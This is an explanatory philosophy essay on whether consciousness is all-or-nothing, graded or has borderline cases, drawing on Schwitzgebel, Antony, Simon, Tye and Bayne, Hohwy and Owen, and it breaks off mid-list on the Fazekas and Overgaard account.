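# Is consciousness all-or-nothing or graded, and should its markers agree?

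## What does it mean to call consciousness all-or-nothing or graded?

To be conscious is to have experiences, such as seeing a colour, feeling a pain or thinking about a problem. Some philosophers and scientists think that a creature is either conscious or not. Others think that consciousness comes in degrees, that it varies in several respects at once, or that some creatures are in between having it and lacking it. The disagreement matters for research because researchers cannot observe another creature's experiences directly. They infer them from speech, brain activity, learning and other signs, which often conflict.

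One much-discussed conflict concerns a young woman in a vegetative state. Patients in this condition, which follows a brain injury, open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking but show no sign of awareness at the bedside. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported that when a recorded voice told the woman to imagine playing tennis, her brain scan showed the same changes as those of healthy volunteers. They concluded that she was certainly conscious. In *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness*, Shea and Bayne (2010) recount critics' objections that she had reported nothing and that her brain might have responded to the words automatically.

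How to interpret the mismatch between the bedside examination and the scan depends partly on what kind of property consciousness is. The woman may have been conscious and the bedside examination missed it, or she may not have been, and the scan picked up processing that can occur without any experience. Both explanations assume that she was either conscious or not, and that one of the two results was wrong. Shea and Bayne also raise the possibility that consciousness comes in degrees and that some patients lie in a "penumbra" between full consciousness and none. In that case, it is less clear that either result was wrong.

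### Phenomenal consciousness, and three things that may be graded

The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness. A creature is phenomenally conscious if, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that creature. There is nothing it is like to be a rock. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, prefers to define the term by examples: the mild pain of a pinch on the back of the hand is conscious, while a reader's knowledge of who was US president in 2010 is not conscious until the reader thinks of it. Phenomenal consciousness is different from being awake, responding to the surroundings or being aware of oneself. As Lee points out in *The Light & the Room*, a dreamer or a paralysed person may lack one or more of these and still have experiences.

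People who ask whether consciousness is graded may have any of three things in mind.

One is a creature's capacity for consciousness. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* phrases this question as "Can it be conscious?", regardless of whether the creature is conscious at the moment. The dispute over whether fish can feel pain is about this capacity. If consciousness requires loops of activity between the thalamus and the cortex, fish cannot feel pain, because they have no cortex.

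Another is a creature's global state, its overall condition, such as wakefulness, dreaming, anaesthesia or coma. A person passes through several global states in a day and keeps the capacity for consciousness throughout. *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework* cites the philosopher McKilliam's comparison with a washing machine, one system that can operate in many different ways.

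The last is awareness of a particular stimulus, such as a word that appears on a screen for a few hundredths of a second. A person who is wide awake and fully capable of consciousness may see the word or miss it.

An answer to one of these questions does not carry over to the others. Awareness of a flashed word might switch on abruptly in every human brain even if the capacity for such awareness evolved in tiny steps. Or every species might clearly have or clearly lack the capacity, even though a person going under anaesthesia loses consciousness gradually. Evidence about one question can therefore mislead about another. Hohwy and Koroma note in *On different ways of being conscious* that researchers have often asked whether the contents of experience are graded, but have far less often asked this about global states. The questions are still partly connected. Schwitzgebel describes a borderline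 conscious creature as one that sometimes enters borderline conscious states and never enters clearly conscious ones. On that description, ruling out borderline states also rules out borderline creatures.

### Four views

Four views recur in the debate, and each can apply to capacities, global states or awareness of a stimulus.

- On the all-or-nothing view, everything is either conscious or not, with no degrees and no borderline cases. A snail has experiences or it has none, and if it has any, it is no less conscious than a human being.
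- On the single-scale view, consciousness comes in degrees that form one ordered scale. A human might be more conscious than an octopus, much as one object is heavier than another.
- On the multidimensional view, conscious creatures or states differ along several dimensions that need not rise and fall together. A dreamer might have richer experiences than a lightly sedated patient and yet be less able to act on them.
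- On the view that there are borderline cases, it is sometimes neither determinately true nor determinately false that consciousness is present. A jellyfish might be such a case, and then no better experiment could discover whether it is "really" conscious, because there would be no such fact to discover.

The all-or-nothing view came first. According to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, researchers began to question it and speak of "levels" of consciousness after work on coma and related conditions suggested that some patients are more conscious than others. In 2016, Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued against this talk of levels. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* summarises their alternative, in which global states of consciousness differ along at least two families of dimensions: the range of experiences possible in a state, and how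 far the creature can use those experiences to act and report.

Hohwy's own position shows that someone can hold more than one of the four views. "You're always either conscious or not conscious," he said in a Monash University release, which Medical Xpress republished as *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016). The rest, he added, is how much a person is conscious of and what the person does with it. He therefore treats the presence of consciousness as all-or-nothing and global states as multidimensional. Lee explains that such combinations are possible because three questions are logically independent: whether consciousness comes in degrees, whether it has several dimensions and whether it can be indeterminate. Something can have several dimensions and still come in degrees. Athleticism, for example, involves speed, strength and stamina, yet some people are more athletic than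 others.

### Degrees are different from borderline cases

Degrees and borderline cases are the two ideas people most often confuse. A lamp on a dimmer switch can shine more or less brightly, so its light has degrees, but even at the lowest setting the lamp is determinately on. Lee gives the example of mass, which some things have more of than others, though everything either has mass or does not. A man with thinning hair, by contrast, may be a borderline case of baldness. He is then neither determinately bald nor determinately not bald, and nobody can identify a single hair whose loss would make him bald.

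Someone who thinks consciousness comes in degrees can therefore also think there is a sharp boundary between having it and lacking it. Schwitzgebel, who rejects this position, calls it the "luminous penny" view. On this view, a sea anemone might have the equivalent of $1.50 of consciousness and a human a million dollars, but there is still a sharp difference between having one cent and having nothing. One can also accept borderline cases without accepting degrees. Lee mentions viruses as borderline cases of life, and a biologist can agree without thinking that an oak is more alive than a beetle.

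A case can leave everyone unsure without being borderline. Doctors may have no idea whether a patient in a coma is conscious, but there may still be a fact about it.

Shea and Bayne's remark about the penumbra puts the two ideas in one sentence, but they have different implications for the woman in the scanner. If she had a low degree of consciousness, then she was conscious, an ideal test would have detected this, and the bedside examination was wrong. If she was a borderline case, then neither "She is conscious" nor "She is not conscious" was determinately true, and there was no correct verdict for an ideal test to give. A doctor or a relative could reasonably care about the difference.

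### Why a faint pain does not settle the matter

Experiences vary by degrees, since pains can be faint or severe and images sharp or blurred, but this does not show that consciousness itself is graded. Lee observes that trees vary in height, age and number of leaves without one being more of a tree than another. Someone with a faint headache determinately feels something, and it would take a further argument to show that a person in agony is *more conscious* and not merely in more pain.

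A person can also definitely be having an experience whose content is vague. In Schwitzgebel's example, someone imagines a speckled hen without imagining any definite number of speckles. Lee compares this to an impressionist painting, which depicts its subject imprecisely using definite brushstrokes.

Lee distinguishes two meanings of "consciousness" here. It can mean whatever makes a creature feel some way at all, which he calls subjectivity, or the particular way the creature feels, which he calls phenomenal character. Nobody doubts that phenomenal character varies in countless ways. The open question is whether subjectivity comes in degrees. The distinction does not rule this out, and Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, argues that most theories of consciousness imply it. His argument rests on what those theories take consciousness to be, and the existence of faint pains would not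 have been enough to support the conclusion.

A similar problem arises when experimenters ask volunteers to rate what they saw. If people describe a briefly shown picture as a "brief glimpse" on some trials and a "clear experience" on others, the difference may lie in how clear the experience was, with consciousness fully present both times. *Four-Dimensional Graded Consciousness* (2017) adds that such ratings may partly measure how well people can inspect their own experience.

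### Markers, tests and what they can miss

A marker of consciousness is an observable feature that researchers take as evidence of it, such as a verbal report, a pattern in a brain signal, or an ability to learn in a certain way. A test is a procedure that checks for a marker. The recorded instruction to imagine tennis and the scan together make up a test, and the brain activity that the instruction causes is the marker.

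A test's sensitivity is the share of conscious cases that pass it, and its specificity is the share of unconscious cases that fail it. Suppose 100 conscious patients and 100 unconscious ones take a test, and 30 of the conscious patients pass while 95 of the unconscious ones fail. The test has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 95%. A pass is good evidence of consciousness, since conscious patients pass six times as often as unconscious ones. A fail is much weaker evidence of unconsciousness, because 70 of the conscious patients fail too. Shea and Bayne call it an error of omission to judge a conscious being unconscious and an error of commission to judge an unconscious being conscious. They add that which error is worse is partly an ethical question.

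Two tests with different sensitivities will disagree about many patients even if each patient is either conscious or not. A conflict between a bedside exam and a brain scan therefore doesn't prove that consciousness is graded, because the conflict may arise only from one test being too insensitive.

Researchers cannot assemble one group of patients known to be conscious and another known not to be, at least among patients whose status is in doubt. Statisticians would call consciousness in others a hidden variable, meaning that researchers do not observe it directly but infer it from the pattern of several measures. Doctors do the same when they infer an infection from a fever, a cough and a blood count, or physical fitness from a resting pulse and a running time. An infection is roughly either present or absent, while fitness comes in degrees and may turn out to be several loosely related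 things, such as strength and endurance. In statistical terms, the four views disagree about which of these consciousness resembles.

### Two theories

Theories of consciousness give different answers. In global workspace theory, becoming conscious of a stimulus is the same thing as the brain making information about it widely available, so that memory, speech and planning can all use it. *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* simulated a brain network in which short stimuli caused only a brief pulse of activity in the early areas, while those that lasted longer than a threshold set off a sudden, self-amplifying spread into higher areas, which the paper calls ignition. The theory therefore predicts that awareness of a single stimulus begins abruptly.

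Integrated information theory begins with features that its proponents attribute to every experience, such as being specific and forming a single whole. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) turns these features into requirements on a physical system's causal powers, which must form a whole that no division into parts can fully account for. The theory then assigns the system a quantity of consciousness, Φ (the Greek letter phi), so it is well suited to describing consciousness in degrees. However, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrated information theory* that a supporter can replace this single number with several. They also point out that nobody has yet computed Φ for any real physical system.

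The workspace theory and integrated information theory each have both all-or-nothing and graded elements. In the workspace theory, ignition is all-or-nothing, but it concerns one stimulus in one brain. Across species, Schwitzgebel argues, the sharing of information within a nervous system looks like a matter of degree, and he sees no reason to expect a sharp line between animals that have a workspace and animals that do not. Integrated information theory treats the amount of consciousness as a quantity but sets a strict condition on where consciousness occurs. As Barrett and colleagues explain it, a patch of matter is conscious only if a related measure, its system integrated information, is greater than that of every other patch that overlaps with it. A patch that falls short by even the smallest margin has no consciousness of its own.

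## Can there be borderline cases of consciousness?

Integrated information theory is unusual in setting a strict condition for consciousness. Most theories link consciousness to something that comes in degrees, such as the sharing of information within a brain, and give no exact threshold. If there is no exact threshold, some creatures are presumably borderline cases. Yet many philosophers think such cases are impossible, because they cannot see what one would be.

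In 2009, Schwitzgebel found it hard to accept either a sharp line or borderline cases. In his blog post *One reason I'm worried about my concept*, he wrote that the only plausible place for a sharp line among animals was between human beings and all the others. Evolution made that line a problem, since someone would have to say which of *Homo erectus*, *Homo habilis* and the australopithecines had experiences. But he could not picture how it could be vague whether a creature had experiences, in the way it can be vague whether a man losing his hair is bald or whether a bottle hanging half out of a backpack is in it. By 2023 he had decided that whether a creature has experiences can be vague.

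### Why borderline cases seem impossible

People who believe in a sharp line often compare consciousness to a light, which is on even when it is dim. Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, denies that it can be vague, at a given moment, whether a creature is having any experience. He grants that experiences can be more or less intense, but he thinks that a creature with the faintest experience is conscious without qualification. He also grants that it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle, since there is an experience either way.

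The usual argument for this runs as follows.

1. If there could be borderline cases of consciousness, we could conceive of one.
2. To conceive of one, we would have to imagine what it is like to be in that state.
3. If the state we imagine has any feel, however faint or confused, it is conscious.
4. If it has no feel, it is not conscious.
5. Any state we imagine either has some feel or has none.
6. So we cannot conceive of a borderline case, and there cannot be one.

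It is hard to imagine a borderline case of consciousness even in waking up. Someone who tries to imagine the passage from dreamless sleep to waking imagines nothing, then nothing, then something. The haze of the first moments isn't a borderline case, because feeling hazy is an experience. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021) offered a real case. During retinal surgery under a local anaesthetic, the reader had heard the surgeon and the anaesthetist talking, but only in patches and without taking in what they said. Schwitzgebel replied that anyone who determinately has some experience, even a little, is determinately conscious. The patient could have been a borderline case only at moments between having a little experience and having none.

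The argument depends mostly on its first two steps. Many things exist that people cannot imagine, so those who believe in a sharp line need a reason to think that a borderline case of consciousness would be different. Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon each offer one.

### Antony: nothing plays the part of the hairs

Antony's *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008) gives four conditions for conceiving of a borderline case of anything and argues that conscious states fail some of them. As Schwitzgebel explains the central idea, we understand borderline baldness by imagining a row of men, from clearly not bald to clearly bald, each with slightly less hair than the last. To understand borderline consciousness, we would need a similar row in which something varies in small steps, as the amount of hair does.

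Antony considers two kinds of feature that might make something a borderline case of consciousness. The first is something like a point of view or a felt quality, but anything with even a little of this is already conscious. The second is a physical or functional feature, such as the complexity of a brain. But our concept of consciousness leaves open what consciousness depends on. Materialists, who think that everything is physical, use the same concept as dualists, who think that experience is something over and above the physical. So we can't conclude from the concept alone that a creature is a borderline case because its brain falls halfway along a series of increasingly complex brains.

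A sharp concept would make trouble for most theories of consciousness. In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), Antony argued that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp, and also correct, then common versions of three kinds of theory are false:

- the identity theory, on which conscious states are brain states;
- functionalism, on which a state is conscious because of what it does in the creature's mental life;
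- dualism, in versions that link experience to complex physical or functional properties.

Suppose that being conscious is the same thing as sharing enough information across the brain. Some brains will be borderline cases of sharing enough, so they will also be borderline cases of being conscious. If consciousness has no borderline cases, it is not the sharing of enough information. Dualists who think a law of nature makes experience appear once a brain is complex enough would then need that law to fix exactly where "enough" begins.

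Simon agrees with Antony that consciousness is sharp but does not think Antony has shown it. He says that Antony's requirement for vagueness, taken literally, is so weak that consciousness meets it. The stronger version Antony seems to intend may be so strict that even "bald" would not count as vague. Simon also points out that someone might think a conscious being must, by definition, be functionally complex. A series of increasingly complex creatures would then provide the series Antony says is missing.

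### Simon's argument from zombies

Simon replaces Antony's requirement with his own Positive Characterization Thesis, which holds that every borderline case has some description that *shows* a competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, a man who is five feet ten is a borderline case of being tall among ordinary European men. Telling people his height shows them why he is a borderline case, while telling them that he is one only asserts it.

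Simon's next premise is that philosophical zombies, creatures physically identical to human beings but without any experience, are conceivable. He means that nobody could deduce the presence of experience from physical facts alone, however many they had. He does not need the more controversial claim that zombies could really exist.

A purely physical description of a supposed borderline case might cover a slug's nervous system, or a signal that reaches almost enough of the brain. If zombies are conceivable, any such description leaves open the possibility that the creature has no experience. A description that showed the creature to be a borderline case would rule that out. So no physical description can show that a creature is a borderline case, and by Simon's thesis there are no borderline cases unless some other kind of description can show this.

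He finds no description that can identify a borderline case of consciousness. We might say that someone definitely feels either pain or nothing, but that it is vague which. We would then have to explain what a borderline case of feeling pain is, if it is not some other feeling. We might instead describe the half-sleep that Italians call *dormiveglia*, but that description is consistent with a sharp cut-off whose position we don't know.

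Simon allows one possible exception. According to Russellian monism, physics describes how matter is arranged and how it behaves but not its inner nature, and consciousness depends on this inner nature. If that is right, people who understood it might be able to describe borderline cases that we cannot.

The argument depends heavily on the Positive Characterization Thesis. Simon supports it with words like "tall", "rich" and "orange", where the facts that make something borderline are easy to state. But on his own premise, physical facts don't reveal even the clear cases of consciousness. No physical description of a woman who is wide awake rules out her being a zombie, yet nobody infers that she is not clearly conscious. It is hard to see why physical facts should have to reveal borderline cases when they don't reveal clear ones. Simon answers that vagueness, by its nature, can in principle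 be detected by competent speakers. But he accepts that they cannot detect some kinds of indeterminacy, and he reserves "vague" for the kind they can. He leaves open whether consciousness is indeterminate in some other way, so even if his argument succeeds, there might be creatures about which neither "conscious" nor "not conscious" is determinately true.

### Why Tye changed his mind

Michael Tye used to think that consciousness is vague, but Schwitzgebel's post *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021) notes that Tye had not defended the idea in detail. One of Tye's examples was a listener with headphones who hears quieter and quieter sounds until they cannot tell whether there was a sound at all.

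In his 2021 book, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, Tye rejects the example. He now thinks the listener consciously hears throughout, and consciously hears silence at the end, so only the content of the experience changes. He also now thinks that we cannot conceive of any borderline case, and that the best explanation for this is that consciousness is sharp. But he still believes that consciousness would have to be vague if it depended only on complex physical properties. Most of his new view is an attempt to escape this paradox.

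According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, Tye's solution is to distinguish ordinary consciousness from what he calls consciousness*. Consciousness* is a what-it's-likeness without content that belongs to the basic particles of matter, and Tye takes it to be sharp. Since all matter has it, it does not begin at any point in evolution or in a brain's development. People and animals are conscious in the ordinary sense when consciousness* passes from their particles to mental representations that are "poised" to guide action and thought. Tye compares this to a play, which may have elegant acts but is elegant as a whole only if they fit together in the right way. Rocks and trees are not conscious in the ordinary sense because, although their particles have consciousness*, they have no poised representations.

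Tye's view is weakest in explaining how consciousness* passes from particles to animals. He admits that it can be a vague matter whether a representation is poised, and Schwitzgebel takes him to accept that it can therefore be indeterminate whether an animal is conscious. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews instead takes him to hold that consciousness* either passes to the whole animal or does not. The reviewer asks why it should pass in one borderline arrangement and not in another that is almost the same. Tye had criticized ordinary physicalists for having to draw an arbitrary line of this kind. Depending on the reading, then, either a snail may still be a borderline case or Tye must draw an arbitrary line himself. Either way, attributing consciousness* to every particle does little to settle whether snails have experiences.

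### Schwitzgebel's four options

Schwitzgebel approaches the question from the other direction. He begins with all the general answers that someone could give to the question of which things are conscious:

- Nothing is.
- Everything is.
- Some things are and the rest are not, with a sharp boundary between them.
- Some things are, some are not, and some are borderline cases.

One of these must be true. Schwitzgebel argues that naturalists, who think consciousness arises from ordinary biological or functional processes, should reject the first three.

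Eliminativists hold that nothing is conscious, because they think the concept of consciousness carries false assumptions, such as that experience is immaterial or that we can never be mistaken about it. Schwitzgebel finds this very hard to believe. He also replies that eliminativists will still want a word for the psychological property that the standard examples of conscious states share and the standard examples of unconscious states lack. That property, too, must have either a sharp boundary or borderline cases.

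Panpsychists, who think that everything is conscious, face a similar problem. If an electron is conscious, they must say whether every combination of particles is too, including pairs of electrons and sets of particles scattered across the universe. If every combination is conscious, each particle in a human body belongs to so many conscious beings that their number has roughly 10⁷⁹ digits. If only some are, panpsychists must say which, and we can again ask whether the division is sharp.

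The remaining alternative to borderline cases is a sharp boundary somewhere between electrons and people. Schwitzgebel objects that nearly every naturalistic theory, not only the workspace theory, bases consciousness on something that comes in degrees. Some theories count animals as conscious if they can learn in certain ways, such as linking two events separated in time. A sharp boundary would then require an exact minimum for the gap an animal's memory must bridge. Species also differ by degrees in how well they represent their own mental states and in how much feedback their brains have.

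Some properties in nature are sharp, and Schwitzgebel gives examples. Quantum superposition aside, an electron in a hydrogen atom is either in its lowest orbital or not. A number is either exactly four or not, though it can be a borderline case of "roughly four". The strict condition in integrated information theory is sharp like "exactly four", while conditions such as "enough information sharing" are vague like "roughly four".

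The argument can also run in reverse. Anyone who is more certain that borderline cases are impossible than that naturalism is true can conclude that naturalism, or at least its usual versions, is false. Philip Goff finds vagueness about consciousness unacceptable and turns to panpsychism. Simon, who holds that consciousness is sharp, acknowledges that if he is right, none of the leading analyses can be more than approximately correct. The two sides largely agree that a sharp line is hard to reconcile with an ordinary physicalist or functionalist theory, but they disagree about which to give up.

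### Could a sudden change supply the boundary?

A naturalist who wants to keep the sharp line might look for a process that builds gradually and then changes abruptly, as a wooden beam bends slightly under each extra weight and then snaps. Ignition, in global workspace theory, looks like such a change.

Schwitzgebel replies that even these changes take time. Close inspection would show stages between water and ice, and probably similar stages in a brain, unless consciousness depends on some jump at the quantum level. A sudden change can make borderline states very brief, but someone who thinks they are impossible in principle has to rule out even a millisecond of them.

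Schwitzgebel then presents a dilemma. When water freezes, many of its properties change together. For example, it can be cut into blocks and can support a coin. If the start of consciousness is a big change of this kind, we should expect memory, attention, behaviour and brain activity to change with it. They do change quickly when a person wakes up, but waking is not the start of consciousness, because people dream. The start of REM sleep, with its long, story-like dreams, does not mark it either, because sleepers also report dreams from other stages. Under anaesthesia, different brain networks can change at different times. Schwitzgebel sees something close to a continuum of abilities across species, and he knows of no moment in fetal development when everything changes at once.

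A defender of a sharp line can reply that consciousness switches on suddenly even though hardly anything else changes. Schwitzgebel rejects this reply because a sudden change in consciousness would then have no matching change in the processes that were supposed to explain it, or in the behaviour and brain signals that are our evidence for it. Consciousness would also make little difference to what anyone does.

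Someone who believes in a sharp line can avoid the dilemma by making the first step into consciousness tiny, as on the "luminous penny" view. Schwitzgebel illustrates the least possible experience with a visual field that shrinks to a grey dot, which then goes out. He objects that no animal is a plausible candidate for this minimum. Lizards have good eyesight, so if they are conscious at all, they presumably see more than a grey dot. The senses of ants and snails are also far from minimal. Continuing to look for something simple enough leads close to panpsychism. David Chalmers, for instance, considered experience in a thermostat, which registers only whether the room is too cold.

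This last objection assumes that an animal's experience is about as rich as its senses, which may be false. The human visual system does a great deal of processing that nobody experiences, and a lizard could see almost entirely through such processing and have very little experience. The dilemma about sudden changes is harder to answer, but it supports a modest conclusion. Schwitzgebel claims only that borderline consciousness probably occurs sometimes, somewhere, and does not deny that sudden changes in the brain are typical and important. He would be right even if every borderline state lasted only a few milliseconds, in which case doctors could nearly always assume that a patient was either conscious or not. A general argument about graded processes cannot show whether borderline cases are common enough to affect how anyone should interpret a test.

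### The reply on inconceivability

Borderline cases of consciousness may still seem to make no sense, and Schwitzgebel admits that he shares this feeling. He thinks it comes from an impossible demand to imagine what it is like to be in a borderline state, and he rejects the second step of the argument from inconceivability, which makes that demand. There is nothing it is determinately like to be in such a state, so anyone who imagines a definite feel has imagined a conscious state instead. Similarly, someone looking for borderline bald men through a filter that shows only definitely bald men will find none, but this doesn't mean that there are none.

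In a weaker sense, he says, we can conceive of borderline cases. The idea contains no contradiction, unlike that of a four-sided triangle, and we can think of clear cases on either side and suppose that something lies between them. A child may object to the square root of minus one because nobody can own that many sheep, but mathematicians use such numbers without difficulty. Similarly, if we knew that global workspace theory was true, and knew which workspaces were clearly large enough for consciousness and which were clearly too small, we could study those in between and would perhaps stop wanting to know what the borderline cases felt like.

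Antony anticipated something like this reply and answered that our failure to find borderline cases through introspection does not show that there are any. Schwitzgebel agrees. He bases his case for borderline states on the graded processes behind consciousness, and he needs the reply only to explain why we cannot imagine the states that those processes lead us to expect.

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds a different explanation, based on Thomas Nagel's distinction between imagining a mental state from the inside and from the outside. We imagine an experience from the inside by putting ourselves into a state that resembles it. If the experience is borderline conscious, the imagining may be only borderline conscious too, so the attempt never quite succeeds. We imagine a mental state from the outside when, for example, we think about a signal that reaches half the brain. If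 consciousness consists in that kind of signalling, we may already have conceived of a borderline case without recognising it. The reviewer cites Geoffrey Hall's *Is Consciousness Vague?* (2022), which explores in detail how vagueness in consciousness might spread to our knowledge of it, so that nobody could definitely know that a borderline case was borderline. Hall therefore bases his criticism of Antony and Simon on the logic of vagueness and knowledge, rather than on the limits of imagination, as Schwitzgebel does.

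A further objection came up in the comments on *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness*. One man with plenty of hair can be closer to baldness than another, but it is hard to think of two clearly conscious states of which one is closer to being unconscious. In his 2023 article, Schwitzgebel gives two possible answers. The first is that not every vague word works like "bald". Cars, buses and bicycles all seem equally good examples of vehicles, although a motor home without its wheels is a borderline case. The second is that less vivid experiences, or those that fewer parts of the brain can use, may really be closer to the border. He prefers not to rely on the second answer because it would commit him to more than he needs.

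### A vague word or a vague property?

If it is sometimes indeterminate whether to call a creature conscious, the indeterminacy might come from the word rather than the creature. David Papineau has argued that "conscious" could equally well refer to any of several material properties that go together in normal human beings, such as a type of brain state and the role that state plays. He compares it to an Inuit word for whale oil, at a time when traders had introduced a petroleum product that looked and burned just like it. Each barrel held one definite liquid, but there may be no answer to whether the old word applied to the new product, because nobody had ever needed to decide whether the word stood for a substance or for anything with the right appearance and use.

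If consciousness is like this, an artificial creature with silicon parts could be an indeterminate case because it had the right organisation in the wrong material. With a snail, the question is instead whether it has enough of whatever matters. Schwitzgebel defends only this second sort of indeterminacy. He suspects that "conscious" refers to one kind of property, the obvious one that a pain and a visual sensation share, and he argues that this property has borderline cases. Antony rejected Papineau's argument in *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006).

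Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism*, apply the idea that there may be no fact of the matter to the larger dispute over whether phenomenal consciousness exists. Illusionists say it does not, while many other physicalists say it does and is physical. Since the two camps agree completely about what the world contains, Brown and Papineau deny that either camp's idea of what consciousness requires is too strict or too lenient.

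The difference between how we describe things and how they are also weakens the case for a sharp line. In the nineteenth century, many people would have said that life could have no borderline cases, because living things had a vital force and everything else lacked it. Biologists later gave up the idea of a vital force and came to regard viruses as borderline cases. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that our conviction that consciousness has no borderline cases may come from a similar assumption, that experience is some extra non-physical stuff. Tye rejects the comparison. He argues that if our concept of experience changed in that way, we would have to say that experience had never existed, which is absurd. The reviewer replies that we would only have to say that we had been wrong about its nature, just as biologists did not conclude that nothing had ever been alive.

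Consciousness might also be sharp if it is the property of sharing at least some exact amount of information, rather than the vague property of sharing "enough". But then it is hard to explain why the word "consciousness" should refer to sharing that amount and not a very slightly larger one, and Simon concedes that his own argument gives materialists no way to choose. Schwitzgebel adds that if nothing important changes at the chosen amount, we have no reason to care about that property in particular.

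Some philosophers of language think that every vague term has an exact cut-off. On their view, a precise number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else, but nobody can know what it is. Schwitzgebel can accept this. He would then say that the edge of consciousness, like the edge of green, is hard to find and seldom worth finding.

### Where the borderline cases might be

If borderline consciousness exists, Schwitzgebel expects it wherever a series of tiny steps leads from clear unconsciousness to clear consciousness. His candidates include animals of middling complexity, fetuses at some stage of development, and people entering or leaving dreamless sleep or anaesthesia. Which animals are candidates depends on the theory of consciousness. If consciousness requires the flexible learning found in bees, land snails and slugs might be borderline cases. If it requires a sophisticated ability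 to represent oneself, even social mammals and birds might be borderline.

A person who is wide awake might also have borderline states. Most people consciously see an image shown for 200 milliseconds before another replaces it, but not one shown for only 30. At durations in between, viewers are often unsure whether there was an image. Suppose a viewer can report the image when the experimenter asks in one way but not in another. If being conscious of something is closely tied to being able to report it, this might be a borderline case of consciousness, and neither answer would be wrong. Someone who believes in a sharp line would say that the viewer either saw the image or didn't, so one of the answers was wrong.

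## Can one creature or state be more conscious than another?

Even if nothing is ever a borderline case of consciousness, some conscious creatures might be more conscious than others. Doctors and neuroscientists often say that a patient's "level" of consciousness falls under anaesthesia and rises again as the drug wears off.

In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), Bayne, Hohwy and Owen rejected this talk of levels. They argued that being conscious does not come in degrees, and that no single scale can order global states because those states differ along several dimensions. These two claims rest on quite different arguments, and a reader can accept either without the other.

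### The argument from points of view

The argument against degrees is short. As Lopez (2024), in *Degrees of Attention and Degrees of Consciousness*, sets it out, it runs:

1. Consciousness requires a subjective point of view.
2. Subjective points of view do not come in degrees.
3. So consciousness does not come in degrees.

A creature has a subjective point of view if things seem some way to it. A drowsy person's point of view may be dim and narrow, but they still have one. *The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on a philosophy blog, similarly says that there is definitely something it is like to be only partly awake as an anaesthetic takes effect. On this account, "barely conscious" describes how awake people are, or how much they can make out, not how much consciousness they have.

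Lopez notes that philosophers have questioned both premises. Thomas Metzinger has described minimal forms of consciousness with no division between a subject and what it is aware of. Others point to states in which the sense of self dissolves. If these states are conscious but involve no point of view, the first premise is false. The second premise is false if a first-person perspective can involve more or less subjectivity, which Lopez thinks Sebastián's work on minimal self-awareness suggests. Neither objection is decisive. For example, someone whose sense of self has dissolved may still have a point of view, since things still seem some way to them.

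The conclusion also does not follow from the premises as they stand. Being a good parent requires having a child, and people either have a child or do not, yet some parents are better than others. So something that comes in degrees can require something that does not. Lopez suggests that Bayne, Hohwy and Owen could repair the argument by saying that being conscious *just is* having a subjective point of view. The conclusion would then follow, but the argument would depend on a substantial claim about what consciousness is. People who think that consciousness is the sharing of information across a brain could reply that having a point of view is also a matter of sharing information, and that it comes in degrees.

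### Why some global states cannot be ranked

The claim about global states rests instead on Bayne, Hohwy and Owen's two families of dimensions: the range of experiences possible in a state and how far people can use those experiences. In a state with a narrow range, people may experience colours, movements and sounds but be unable to recognise objects or understand words. Medical Xpress gives the example of a brain-injured patient who may hear the voices of loved ones at the bedside, or only unintelligible noises.

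Dreaming and light sedation show why this is a problem for a single scale. A dreamer may see a crowded street, recognise old friends and feel afraid, but usually can't tell anyone about it at the time or act on their real surroundings. A lightly sedated patient may have dull, patchy experiences but still be able to answer a question or squeeze a doctor's hand. Suppose we score each state out of ten for range of experience and for control, using the invented numbers below.

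| State | Range of experience | Control | Average | Average if control counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide awake | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dreaming | 9 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Lightly sedated | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The dreamer ranks higher if range and control count equally, but the sedated patient ranks higher if control counts three times as much as range. The scores don't determine which weighting is right. Being wide awake ranks above both states under any weighting, because it scores higher on each dimension. The result is a partial order, in which only some pairs can be ranked.

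The missing weights could be set by agreement, as they were for the decathlon, where athletics officials agreed on a table that converts each time and distance into points. But the claim that the dreamer is *really* more conscious than the patient requires weights with a basis in fact, not just agreement. Integrated information theory would provide that basis if the theory were correct and its single number, Φ, measured how conscious a system was. Without a theory of that kind, the ranking depends on what the person doing the ranking cares about.

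The argument also assumes that the dimensions can vary separately in real people. If range and control always rose and fell together, a single number would describe both well enough, and talk of levels would do little harm. Experiments can partly settle whether the dimensions vary separately.

Hohwy and Koroma discuss an alternative to levels, in which global states are "modes", or different ways of being conscious. A doctor who thinks in modes asks what patients can experience and what they can do with those experiences, rather than how conscious they are. In 2017 Bayne, Hohwy and Owen applied the idea to diagnosing brain-injured patients and argued for finer-grained categories.

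### Degrees along several dimensions

Peter Fazekas and Morten Overgaard replied to the 2016 paper that consciousness can have many dimensions and still come in degrees. Their own account is mainly about awareness of particular things, such as a briefly shown word. They describe four ways in which such an experience can be degraded, and match each to a feature of the brain's representation of the word:

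- The experience may be fragmented, so that the viewer catches only some of the letters. This depends on how available the representation is to working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds.
- It may be less salient, as when the word looks faint. This depends on the intensity of the representation.
- It may be too generic, so that the viewer sees that there was a word but not which one. This depends on precision.
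- It may be flash-like, gone almost as soon as it came. This depends on stability.

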